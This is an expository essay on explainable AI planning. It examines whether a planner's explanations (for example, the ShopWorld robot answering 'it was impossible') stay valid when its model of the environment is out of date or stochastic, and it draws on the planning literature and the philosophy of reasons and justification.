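# Whether a planner's explanations hold when its model of the environment is wrong or stochastic

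## How a planner explains itself when its model is assumed correct

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, chooses actions by working out their consequences in advance. The planner computes a course of action from a description of the current situation, the available actions and the goal. Engineers have used planners to steer underwater inspection vehicles, automate drilling and control voltage in electricity networks. People who must approve the plans, or work alongside the machines that carry them out, often want to know the reasons for them. Explainable planning is the study of how a planner can provide those reasons.

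The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines it by a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, an initial state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An MDP is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1, so that each action in a given state has exactly one possible next state, and stochastic otherwise. Most MDPs also have a reward R, a number for each transition that measures how good or bad it is.

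A trajectory is one sequence of states and actions that occurs or could occur. A plan fixes the actions in advance, whereas a policy π gives an action π(s) for every state s, and so also covers states that the agent reaches only by accident. The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward it brings on average when the agent starts from s. It obeys the equation

V(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · [R(s, π(s), s′) + V(s′)],

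where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

In a stochastic MDP, the optimal choice is the one with the best result on average. Suppose a robot can reach the next floor by a ramp, which always takes three minutes, or by a lift, which takes one minute nine times in ten and eleven minutes when it jams. The lift takes two minutes on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11). If only time matters, the lift is the optimal choice, even on a day when it jams.

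The planner does this arithmetic using a model, its own representation of which states follow from which actions. The environment is what the agent acts in, and its dynamics may differ from the model's. If the real lift jams three times in ten, it takes four minutes on average and the ramp is better. A planner with the old figure in its model will keep choosing the lift because its calculations will still favour it.

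Planning researchers have long used models that they know to be simpler than the environment. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists the assumptions of classical planning: a finite, static world with one actor, no concurrent actions, no explicit time, determinism and no uncertainty. In the textbook that his slides accompany, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025, *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*) write that most real environments do not meet every assumption, but that such models can still be worth having because they are relatively easy to build and use.

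### Why this rather than that

A "why" question usually means "why A rather than B?", and the right answer depends on B. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. A contrastive explanation compares what was done (the fact, A) with an alternative (the foil, B).

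In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) list six questions that a planner should be able to answer: Why did you do that? Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done? Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? Why can't you do that? Why do I need to replan now? Why do I not need to replan now? They point out that when a plan is short enough to take in at a glance, a user who asks only "why did you do that?" probably has a different action in mind.

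When a user suggests a different action, Fox and colleagues have the system run the plan up to the disputed point, apply the user's action, plan again from the resulting state, and compare the two plans. This requires care, because the planner may simply undo the user's action and return to its old plan. They illustrate the comparison with two rovers that collect samples and take pictures. A user wonders why Rover0 took a certain rock sample when Rover1 could have done so. Fox and colleagues delete Rover0's sampling action from the model and plan again. The new plan takes 63 time units against 53 for the original, so the answer is that the user's suggestion leads to a worse plan. They concede that this is not very satisfying and look for a better explanation. The one they find consists entirely of facts about the model. Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and only Rover1 carries the right camera,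 so taking the rock sample is the one useful job Rover0 can do.

Krarup and colleagues turned the recipe into a general procedure. To check that people ask contrastive questions, they first had fifteen participants watch animations of three planning problems and write down their questions. Of the 168 questions, 89.9% were contrastive "why" questions. The procedure turns the foil into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning model, runs the planner on this restricted model, and compares the new plan with the original. In their worked example, two warehouse robots named Tom and Jerry deliver two pallets in 20.003 time units, and a user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet. The system adds to the goal a marker that becomes true only if Tom loads that pallet. The best plan the planner finds with this constraint takes 23.502 time units.

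The system can turn a user's question into more than one reasonable constraint, and the wording it chooses changes the answer. When the user asks why Tom did not set up a particular shelf, the planner satisfies the constraint with a pointless detour in which Tom sets up the shelf and nobody uses it. That plan takes 23.004 units. If the constraint also requires the action to contribute to a goal, the figure rises to 29.003.

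Krarup and colleagues compare the plan with the user's alternative, or foil, without assuming that the planner's model is correct or that the planner finds the best plan. If the foil turns out better, the system should acknowledge it. If the planner finds no plan, the system reports only that failure, since the search may have missed one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines an explanation more narrowly, as something that lets the listener verify either that the planning method would not have produced the foil or that the chosen plan is at least as good as the foil. Much of the survey covers model reconciliation, which explains a plan by changing the listener's model until the plan looks optimal in it. Under the survey's definition, an explanation could not report that the foil is better than the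 plan.

### The shopping robot

The assumption of a correct model is easiest to examine in a system small enough to check by hand. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes such a system and states its assumptions openly. The system is six years old and was not designed for large problems (its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, among other things), but it leaves open a general difficulty.

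Their test environment, ShopWorld, contains a robot that goes shopping for its owner. The robot can pick up an object, put it down, buy it if it has enough money, or leave the store, which ends the episode. Instead of rewards it has rules in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. In this notation F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step, and G φ means that φ is true now and at every later step. The robot has two rules:

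F(leftStore ∧ holding)

G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

The F rule describes the errand, which requires the agent to be outside the store holding the object at some point. The G rule forbids shoplifting, so the agent must never be outside the store holding something unpaid for. The errand has priority 0 and the ban on shoplifting has priority 1. Rules of different priority cannot be traded off against each other, so no number of completed errands makes up for a theft. Rules of equal priority can be traded off at a rate that depends on their weights.

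To plan with these rules, the system translates each one into a small automaton that reads the trajectory step by step and detects when the errand is completed or the ban is broken. It joins the automata to the MDP, so that each state also records the status of each rule. A completed errand scores 1, a broken ban scores −1, and anything else scores 0. The planner then looks for the policy with the best expected scores, comparing scores on the highest-priority rules first. If the robot has enough money, it picks up the object, buys it and leaves; otherwise, it just leaves.

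The word "expected" in that last step means that the planner can handle chance. Kasenberg and colleagues note that it works in any MDP. It is based on a planner that Kasenberg and Scheutz built for stochastic MDPs, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot had to deal with a person who moved between rooms and made messes at random. Kasenberg and colleagues assume determinism only when the robot has to explain itself.

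### From a question to an answer

The explainer runs after the robot has acted. The user asks "Why ψ?", where ψ is again a statement in temporal logic, this time about the robot's behaviour. For example, "Why didn't you leave the store holding the object?" becomes "Why G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding)?". The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. It checks the premise. If ψ is false of the actual trajectory, the answer is that the thing the user asks about did not happen.
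2. It tests whether not-ψ is achievable, by solving a planning problem in which not-ψ is the only rule. If no trajectory in the model makes not-ψ true, the answer is that the alternative was impossible.
3. It computes the best trajectory with not-ψ. To do so it adds not-ψ to the robot's rules at a priority above all the others and plans again. The new trajectory has to make not-ψ true, and within that limit it respects the original rules as far as possible.
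4. It lists the rules that the actual trajectory breaks and the rules that the alternative breaks, and compares the two lists.

For each broken rule, the algorithm also computes minimal evidence, the smallest set of time-stamped facts that proves the violation. For example, the robot without money failed its errand, and the evidence is that it was not holding the object at step 0 or step 1. The evidence against the best alternative, picking up the object and walking out, is that at step 2 the robot would have been outside, holding the object, without having bought it.

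In a slightly more complex version of the example, the shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one and buys the glasses. Here the system counts how many objects break each rule. If a user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the system answers that the robot bought the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, the answer is that this was impossible. If the user asks why it didn't leave the store with everything, the system answers that the robot could have, but only by breaking more important rules. In response to follow-up questions, the system explains that the robot would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and left without paying for the glasses, which is worse than leaving without the watch.

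*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper that also tests the wording on people, adds a case in which the alternative is just as good. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, by buying the watch. These answers are based on simple counts.

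| Trajectory | Unpaid items taken out (priority 1) | Items not brought out (priority 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses, leave (what happened) | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch, leave | 0 | 1 |
| Pick up both, buy the watch, leave | 1 | 0 |

The comparison starts with the priority 1 column and moves on only if there is a tie. Taking both items loses in that column. Buying the watch ties in both columns, so the rules don't favour the glasses.

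### Where the two assumptions do their work

The explainer assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent fully knows its dynamics. The premise check needs neither assumption, because a correct record of the trajectory is enough to determine whether the robot bought the glasses.

The answer "it was impossible" depends on the model being both correct and deterministic. The algorithm gives this answer after searching the model and finding no trajectory in which the robot buys both items; the robot has not actually tried to buy them. If the model contains an old price for the watch, or leaves out an action that would lower the price, the search still finds nothing and the user gets the same answer. The user also has little to check, because the algorithm doesn't try to find out what about the environment rules the alternative out, as Kasenberg and colleagues note in a footnote.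 The test gives a yes or no because the model is deterministic. Suppose instead that the till gives a discount at random, one time in five, and that the robot can afford both items with the discount. The best policy for buying both then succeeds with probability 0.2. The algorithm has no answer for this case, because it can only explain that an alternative is impossible or respond to a trajectory that exists.

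The explanation "It would have broken more important rules" relies on the assumptions in a different way. After the algorithm plans again with not-ψ as the top rule, it needs a trajectory from the new policy to show the user. The policy produces exactly one trajectory if the model is deterministic, but could produce many if the model includes chance. If a guard stops half of all shoplifters at the door, for example, there is no single thing that the robot "would have done" after picking up the glasses. The explanation relies even more clearly on the planner knowing its environment, because nobody ever runs the alternative trajectory and everything the user hears about it comes from the model.

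The comparison itself also sets one trajectory against another. This is harmless in a deterministic model, because the chosen policy could have produced only the actual trajectory, so judging the trajectory also judges the choice. In a stochastic model, a good choice can lead to a bad trajectory. On the day the lift jams, the robot's actual trajectory takes eleven minutes, while the ramp would have taken three. Comparing the two trajectories makes taking the lift look like a mistake, though it was the right choice.

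These assumptions also explain why the system can tell the user that the alternative was worse or equally good, but never that it was better. Kasenberg and colleagues (2019) assume that the agent has computed an optimal policy and carried it out. If the model is correct and deterministic, the omission is harmless, since no trajectory is better than an optimal one. If the model is wrong, a better one may well exist. Adding the missing answer would not be enough to reveal it, because the explainer evaluates the alternative with the same model that selected the plan. An error about the watch that skewed the planner's choice will skew the explanation in the same direction.

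The same is partly true of replanning under constraints. In the procedure of Krarup and colleagues, the user's alternative can turn out better than the planner's original plan. But the two are compared using the planner's own model, so this result shows that the planner's search was weak. An error in the model stays hidden unless the user happens to know better and rejects the plan, which the procedure explicitly permits.

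### What its authors say about relaxing them

Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In 2019 they called determinism "restrictive", since in a nondeterministic environment the system might have to generate many counterfactual trajectories to explain one decision. They thought empirical research was needed to determine how to explain a bad outcome that came about by chance. In 2020 they wrote that it was still unclear how best to formulate explanations that appeal to random transitions, above all when the actual trajectory broke rules badly through "bad luck". They also cited a finding from Tim Miller's review of the social science of explanation that probabilities probably don't matter much in the explanations people give each other. If that is right, attaching a probability to each answer would not help users much. On their conference poster, they state that an explanation in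 a nondeterministic environment would have to represent several trajectories, or a probability distribution over them.

They have less to offer on the assumption that the agent has full knowledge of its environment. They suggest that future work could cover agents that are still learning the dynamics or that only partly observe their surroundings, and that conversation with the user might help to correct the agent's model as well as its rules. They had already built the part that lets users discuss rules. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a dialogue system in which a user can add or remove a rule, or ask what the robot would have done without one. Without the rule that it must bring everything home, for example, the robot would have left the store. The user cannot change the dynamics, however, such as by supposing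 a different price or a shop assistant who gives discounts.

Later work on contrastive explanation has mostly gone in other directions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the "why P rather than Q?" approach to hybrid domains, where quantities change continuously as well as in steps. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, explains why the user's alternative costs more by deleting details from the planning problem until the two plans cost the same. If the user's truck has to take a long way round, and the difference in cost disappears when a bridge's weight limit is removed from the model, then the weight limit is the explanation. Krarup and colleagues note that planning models are often approximate. Yet their method prefers explanations that change the original problem as little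 as possible, on the premise that it is the most accurate description of the environment available, and they later call it the "ground truth". If the model has the wrong weight limit for the bridge, the method will still name the limit as the cause.

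## What it means for an explanation to be valid

A planner that sends a truck the long way round may name a bridge's weight limit as the reason. If the real bridge could have carried the truck, the explanation may still be an accurate account of how the planner arrived at the detour. Whether it counts as valid depends on which of four claims one has in mind:

1. Fidelity: the explanation reports the computation that actually produced the action.
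2. Model-relative validity: its statements follow from the planner's model.
3. Environment validity: its statements are true of the environment.
4. Justification: it shows that the action was justified.

### An old price

ShopWorld's robot, which answers questions by searching its own model of the shop, can pass some of these tests while failing others. Suppose its owner gives it $20 to buy a pair of glasses. The model lists the glasses at $25. The shop cut the price to $18 that morning, but nobody updated the model, so the robot leaves without them. When the owner asks why, it answers that buying them was impossible.

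The answer has model-relative validity because in the model the robot can buy only what it can afford, so no sequence of actions ends in a purchase. It lacks environment validity because in the shop the robot could have bought the glasses and left with $2 in change.

Fidelity is less clear-cut, because the planner's search never tested whether buying the glasses was possible. The explainer tested this only afterwards, in a second search. But both searches used the same model, and the $25 price ruled out the purchase in both, so the answer is a fair report of why the robot bought nothing. A programmer could instead have given the robot a stock reply, "It was impossible", for every failed errand. If the glasses did cost $25, that reply would follow from the model and be true of the shop, but it would be unrelated to how the robot made its choice.

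People also give explanations that lack fidelity. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes experiments in which people choosing among identical items tended to pick the one on the right. They were unaware of this bias and said they chose the item for some superior feature. An explanation can lack fidelity even if everything in it is true. The current version of *Reasons for Action* (2016) imagines a corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks because the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she tells the public that the tax will reduce child obesity, she may be stating a fact, and a good reason for the tax, but not her reason for introducing it.

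The owner in the shopping example cannot tell from the robot's answer that the price is out of date. Kasenberg and colleagues' system stores a record with each answer, with fields for the evidence and the alternative trajectory. When the answer is "impossible", the record contains only the type of answer and the other fields are empty, so the $25 does not appear in it. If the robot had mentioned the price, an owner who had seen the sale sign could have corrected it.

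A wrong model can also recommend the right action. Suppose the shop's till is out of order all day, which the model also leaves out. Leaving empty-handed is now the best the robot can do, and its answer that buying the glasses was impossible happens to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which a person glances at a stopped clock, believes it is 5 pm and leaves for an appointment, and it happens to be 5 pm. But if the owner relies on the robot's reason and sends it back with another $5, it will fail again at the till.

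| Situation | Reports the computation | Follows from the model | True of the shop | Leaving was the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses cost $25, as in the model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shop has cut the price to $18 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Price cut to $18, till out of order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Glasses cost $25, robot gives a stock reply | no | yes | yes | yes |

The lucky case scores the same as the case in which the model is correct. To distinguish them, we also have to require that the explanation's stated reason be true. "It was impossible because the glasses cost $25" is true if the model is correct but false in the lucky case.

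Even a true explanation may not be valid. Suppose a driver sees a real barn in a district full of convincing fake ones. His belief that it is a barn is true, but most philosophers who discuss the case deny that he knows it, because he would have believed the same of a fake. A robot would be in his position if its whole price list were years old and the glasses happened to be the only item whose price had not changed. Its explanation would be true in every detail but a poor guide to whether to trust its next one. Some philosophers, including John Hyman, hold that a person can be guided by a fact only if they know it. Dustin Locke disagrees, arguing that the driver who heads for the barn is guided by the fact that a barn is there.

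### What a proof guarantees

If an explanation came with a mathematical proof, one might expect the question of validity to be settled. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, designed a system whose explanations are proofs. Their planner records more than a list of actions. It keeps causal links, which state that one step brings about a condition that a later step requires, and it keeps a record of how it broke abstract tasks down into concrete steps. The system turns this information into axioms in first-order logic and answers the question "why is this step in the plan?" by proving that the step is necessary. Four rules allow it to conclude that a step is necessary:

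- the step brings about one of the goals;
- it brings about a condition that another necessary step requires;
- it belongs to the initial plan that came with the problem;
- it came from breaking down another necessary step.

In their example, a phone user wants to send somebody a picture, and the plan begins by opening the photo album. That step is there because it makes it possible to select the picture, which in turn makes it possible to press "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of the task of sending the picture. The proof ends with that task because it is in the initial plan.

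Seegebarth and colleagues call these explanations provably correct with respect to the planner. They write that if the planner is sound, the explanations are always valid, and so "a user can always feel certain about the explanations she is given". That certainty is justified only relative to the model, because every proof rests on the problem specification, which they describe as the "unquestionable" basis for any plan, and doesn't check it. If a software update lets the user select pictures without opening the album, the system can still prove that opening the album is necessary, because its axioms come from the old description of the phone.

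The proof also establishes necessity only in a weak sense. Seegebarth and colleagues explain that a step is necessary if removing it would make this particular plan unworkable. Another plan might reach the goal without it. The ShopWorld robot's "impossible" is a much stronger claim because it covers every trajectory in the model, so it depends on much more of the model being right. A single action missing from the model could make it false, whereas the claim about the photo album concerns only the steps of one plan.

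A proof also doesn't show that the explanation is a good one. Seegebarth and colleagues ran their prototype on a plan with 47 steps (26 concrete and 21 abstract), allowing two seconds for each step. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, with an average of 961, and all of them were proofs. But the system could explain sending a picture by the goal of having it attached to an e-mail, which Seegebarth and colleagues call sound but not reasonable. To remedy this, they added the more abstract goal of transferring the picture to someone.

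They divide explanation into two stages, building the proof and putting it into words, and their guarantee covers only the first. Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show how the second can go wrong. In their example, a robot must serve a coke from the fridge and make sure that there is always coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. It serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling is possible only when the fridge is empty, so the plan contains a causal link from serving the coke, through the empty fridge, to refilling it. By the rules above, serving the coke is necessary because it empties the fridge, which allows the robot to refill it, which achieves a goal. Each link is correct, but if the system words them in the usual way, it tells the user that the robot serves coke in order to have an empty fridge. If it also leaves out the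 middle step to save time, it says that serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge, which is false even in the model.

Lindner and Olz solve this by asking what would have happened if the fridge had still contained a coke after the robot served one. A shorter plan would then have reached the goal, so the empty fridge made refilling necessary as well as possible, and the robot can say that serving the coke "requires" a refill. The same test connects a robot's apology to the fact that it passed too close to someone. Causal links miss this connection because a robot can apologise even when it has done nothing wrong. The test makes the explanation a better account of the model, but it is still calculated from the model and would give a wrong answer if the fridge had actually held two cokes.

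These proofs do not guarantee fidelity either. The record of how the planner broke down its tasks comes from the planner's own search, but the causal links may not. Many planners search forward from state to state and never represent causal links, and Seegebarth and colleagues suggest computing the links for such planners afterwards. Those links would be true of the plan but would have played no part in finding it.

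### The reason acted on and the reason in favour

Philosophers have long written about the gap between what moved an agent to act and what was actually true, and most of them distinguish two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. In the best case they coincide, as when a person takes an umbrella on the grounds that it is raining, and it is.

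Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has. Yet if the man drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief that the bottle contains it explain what he did, just as they would have if the belief had been true. One could therefore say that he did have a reason. Williams refuses, because he thinks claims about a person's reasons also concern what that person would conclude if he deliberated well, and a man who found out what was in the bottle would put it down. Williams still allows that the drinker acts rationally "relative to his false belief".

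Williams adds that a person can have a reason without knowing it, if they are unaware of a fact that would have moved them to act and that bears closely on what they are doing. The robot's situation is closer to this than to that of the man with the petrol, who acts on a reason he doesn't have. The glasses are on the shelf in front of the robot and within its budget, so it has a reason that it misses.

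We could explain why the robot left by saying that the glasses cost $25 or that the robot's model lists them at $25. Only the second statement is true. Philosophers have debated the same choice in explaining human actions. Most hold that an explanation must cite something true, so a man who drinks petrol that he mistakes for gin does so because he believed it was gin, not "because it was gin". Jonathan Dancy once rejected this, arguing that what explains my taking an umbrella can be that it was raining, even if it was not. He now holds, more cautiously, that the explanation is that I acted for the reason that it was raining, which does not commit the speaker to there having been any rain.

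Philosophers also disagree about what the motivating reason is in such cases. Maria Alvarez holds that all reasons are facts, so a person who acts on a falsehood acts on something that merely appears to be a reason. Peter Unger pointed out, in support of this view, that it sounds inconsistent to say that a man's reason was the fact that a shop was about to close, and then to add that the shop was staying open. Others think that a false proposition can be somebody's reason. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* (Singh, 2019) takes motivating reasons to be propositions that the agent represents as counting in favour of the act, and an agent can represent a false proposition in this way. The disagreement is partly about words, but the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the substantial question is whether reasons essentially explain things and settle what one ought to do,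 which only facts can do, or serve as premises in reasoning, which falsehoods can do just as well.

For a planner, the two candidates lead to different sentences. "The glasses cost $25" states the premise the planner used. Its search included a price and a budget but no step about what its model contained, just as a person deciding whether to take an umbrella usually thinks about the weather and not about their own beliefs. "My model lists the glasses at $25" describes the planner from outside. It is true, and the owner can use it to find which entry to check, but it makes no claim about the shop. A robot that attached "according to my model" to every sentence would never be wrong about the environment, because it would never say anything about it.

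### Best in fact and best on the evidence

Whether the robot was justified in leaving is a further question, and "justified" has more than one meaning. The standard example comes from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991). A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint that is not life-threatening. She has three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot find out which is which.

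Jill should prescribe A. Suppose that a cure is worth 100 points, relief 80 and death −1000. Drug A then scores 80, while B and C each score −450 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1000). Yet Jill knows that A is not the drug that would do John the most good. The best action therefore differs from the reasonable one even though all of Jill's beliefs are true, whereas in the petrol case the two differ because of a mistake.

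If a planner in Jill's position explained its choice by saying that A was "the best option", a listener might take this to mean that no other drug would have helped John more. That would be false both in the environment and according to the planner's own model. The statement is true only if "best" means best on average, given the information the planner had.

Objectivists think that what an agent ought to do depends only on the facts, while perspectivists think it depends on the agent's perspective. In Judith Thomson's example, turning on a light at home will, by a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, cause a flash next door and badly burn the neighbour. Objectivism implies that the person ought not to touch the switch. Thomson accepts this, but many people find it hard to believe that someone who turns on their own light has done what they ought not to do. A common compromise is to keep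 both verdicts and use them for different purposes. An adviser tries to tell people what they ought to do given all the facts, while what they ought to do given their beliefs has more to do with whether they are rational or to blame.

Both purposes matter when an owner questions a robot. To decide whether to send the robot back to the shop, the owner needs its explanation judged against the facts. Checking whether its planning software works means judging the explanation against the information the robot had.

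The perspectivist also has to say what counts as the agent's perspective, such as what it knows, what it reasonably believes or what it is in a position to know. Suppose the robot's camera has a clear view of a shelf label showing the new price, but its software never compares labels with the price list. The robot was right to leave given its model, but it ought to have bought the glasses given what it was in a position to know.

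Some utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, now judge acts by their expected rather than actual consequences, because nobody can know in advance which act will turn out best. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that this change does not answer the complaint that their theory is impractical. A planner can calculate expected consequences more easily than a person can, but somebody must first supply the probabilities and the value of each outcome, and the planner's answer is no better than those figures.

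### When ignorance excuses

Objectivists do not have to blame everybody who acts on a false belief, because they can use J. L. Austin's distinction between a justification and an excuse. Justifying an act means showing that it was right, while excusing it means admitting that it was wrong but arguing that the agent is at most partly to blame. For objectivists, someone who unknowingly serves guests a poisoned cake has done the wrong thing but has an excuse.

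The excuse holds only if the host's ignorance was not his fault. A host who kept rat poison in an unmarked jar beside the sugar was just as ignorant, but most people would blame him. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, describe a firm that misses a deadline and explains that its supplier has not delivered the parts. The explanation helps the customer understand the delay, but may not justify it, because the firm may have failed to pay the supplier on time.

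Whether anyone is to blame for a robot's ignorance also depends on how it came about. If the shop cut its price ten minutes before the robot arrived and didn't announce the change, nobody was careless. If the price list was three years old, the responsibility lies with the people who chose the robot's procedure for updating its model, or chose not to give it one, because the robot only follows the procedure it has. So the robot's statement that its model listed the glasses at $25 explains why it left, but doesn't by itself justify or excuse anything. If the robot added that it last checked the price in 2023, the owner could begin to judge whether someone had been careless.

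### From "optimal in my model" to "justified"

Kasenberg and colleagues describe their system's answers as justifications, on the ground that they show the robot's behaviour to satisfy its rules at least as well as any alternative would have. Kasenberg and colleagues had already used the word in the title of their earlier paper. The argument from optimality to justification, written out in full, runs as follows:

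1. In the model, no alternative scores higher than what the robot did.
2. The model includes every alternative the robot really had, and none of them would have scored higher in the environment either.
3. Therefore the robot had no better alternative in the environment.
4. The scores measure what ought to guide the robot.
5. Therefore what the robot did was justified.

Premise 1 holds only if the planner searches correctly and does not stop too early. The premise concerns only the model, so a proof can establish it.

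Establishing premise 2 requires evidence from outside the model, such as a look at the shelf label or an attempt to pay. The premise can be true even when parts of the model are wrong. With the till out of order, the model is wrong about both the price and the till, but premise 2 is still true. In the original case, the wrong price alone makes premise 2 false, so the argument fails. Kasenberg and colleagues cover this premise by assuming that the robot fully understands its environment.

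Premise 4 is about values. ShopWorld's rules make theft worse than a failed errand. Few people would object to that ranking, but the planner takes its rules and their priorities as given. A robot whose rules put the errand first would steal the glasses, and could show just as rigorously that stealing them was optimal.

A defender of the robot can give up premise 2 and argue more modestly that the robot was justified given the information it had. The defender must then replace premise 2 with two others. The first is that an agent uncertain of the facts ought to do what scores best on average according to a reasonable model. Jackson's case supports this, although an objectivist will reply that the case shows only that the agent has an excuse. The second is that the robot's model was reasonable, meaning that it fitted the available evidence and that nobody was careless in building or updating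 it.

To establish that last premise, we need to know where the model's price came from, how old it was, and whether anyone could have noticed the change. The optimality calculation uses none of this information. Given a price of $25, it produces the same policy, and the same answer to the owner, whether that price is a minute old or ten years old.

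## Optimal choices when outcomes are left to chance

A planner may have to explain a bad result even when every probability in its model is correct. It can predict how often each action succeeds, but not whether an action will succeed this time.

Suppose a robot takes a lift that jams one day in ten instead of a reliable ramp. Comparing the two trips on a single day makes its choice look wrong when the lift jams and right otherwise, though the robot makes the same choice for the same reason every day. The lift saves a minute on average, so a comparison of average trip times supports the choice even on days when the lift jams.

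In symbols, the value of taking action a in state s, and following the optimal policy from then on, is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

where V is now the value of the optimal policy. An action is optimal in s if no other action has a higher Q. The formula covers every next state that could occur and gives no special place to the one that did. A jam therefore cannot show that the lift was the wrong choice, and a smooth ride cannot show that it was right. (A jam would tell something to an owner who doubted the model's figure for jams, but here the figure is known.)

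Average travel times can also leave out what matters to the listener. If the owner needs the robot upstairs within five minutes, the ramp is better, because the robot always arrives in time by the ramp but is late one day in ten by the lift. To see this, the owner needs the distribution of travel times, not just the two averages.

### Comparing policies

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to a goal. Route A takes three steps, but with probability 0.4 the robot falls into a trap and never gets out. Route B takes five steps and is safe. If arriving is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1, route A is worth 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 points (counting all three steps even if the robot is trapped) and route B is worth 10 − 5 = 5. B is the better route whenever arriving is worth more than 5 points, and below 5 the robot does best to stay where it is. Choosing A is therefore a mistake, but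 it will look like a good decision the six times in ten that the robot arrives, two steps sooner than it would have on B.

Suppose next that a sign one step along route A shows whether the trap is set that day. The robot can walk to the sign, continue if the way is clear, and otherwise turn back and take route B. This takes three steps with probability 0.6 and seven with probability 0.4, for an average of 4.6, compared with five for going straight to B. When the trap is set, an onlooker sees the robot walk to the sign, turn back, and take seven steps to make a five-step journey. The trajectory alone doesn't justify the detour, so to explain it the robot has to describe its policy, including what it would have done if the way had been clear.

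*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers on agents that learn their policies by trial and error. It sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single choice of action. These largely coincide in a deterministic model, but they can differ when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the detour to the sign is a good choice under a good policy, but on some days it produces a poor sequence.

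A user who suggests an alternative often has a path in mind, but no policy can guarantee that path if actions have random effects. *What are my options?* (Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes alternatives as corridors, which are broad strips of the map that the agent should try to stay inside. The method trains a policy for each corridor. During training, the episode ends with no further reward if the agent leaves the corridor, and the agent receives the optimal value of its position if it reaches the far end. The method then offers the user only the policies whose expected value is close enough to the optimum.

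They point out that an agent could pass this test while getting through the corridor in only 1% of cases, if the reward at the end is large. So they also derive a lower bound on the probability of getting through. In the simplest case, where the agent earns nothing on the way and future rewards count in full, the bound is the policy's value divided by the highest value available at any exit. A policy worth 60 points gets through at least 60% of the time if no exit is worth more than 100 points. If one exit is worth 6,000, the bound is only 1%.

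### Planning as if one outcome were certain

Many planners avoid these calculations by turning the stochastic model into a deterministic one, which is called determinisation. The best-known example is FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). It removes the probabilities from the problem, uses an existing deterministic planner called FF to find a plan, and follows that plan until something unexpected happens. Then it plans again from its current state.

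The original version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. On route A, that outcome is the robot arriving, so in the simplified model A reaches the goal in three steps and B in five. The planner chooses A, and an explainer using the same model would report that A was optimal because it is two steps shorter. That explanation follows from the simplified model but is false of the environment. If the robot got trapped, blaming bad luck would also be misleading, because the problem description included the 0.4 probability of getting trapped and the planner discarded it.

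A later version keeps every outcome but treats each one as a separate action. Route A becomes two actions, "take A and arrive" and "take A and get trapped". The planner picks the first, so it chooses A again, as though the robot could control which outcome occurs.

FF-Replan nevertheless won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, although most of the other entrants reasoned about probabilities. It did not enter in 2006, but when Yoon and colleagues ran the later version on that year's problems, it outperformed every official entrant. It came first in five of the nine problem families and second in the rest. In several of these families a failed action does little harm, as when a robot arm drops a block and can pick it up again. Röger and Keller's lecture slides, *Planning and Optimization* (2018), list two conditions that suit the method: actions that either succeed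 or fail, and probabilities that are unreliable.

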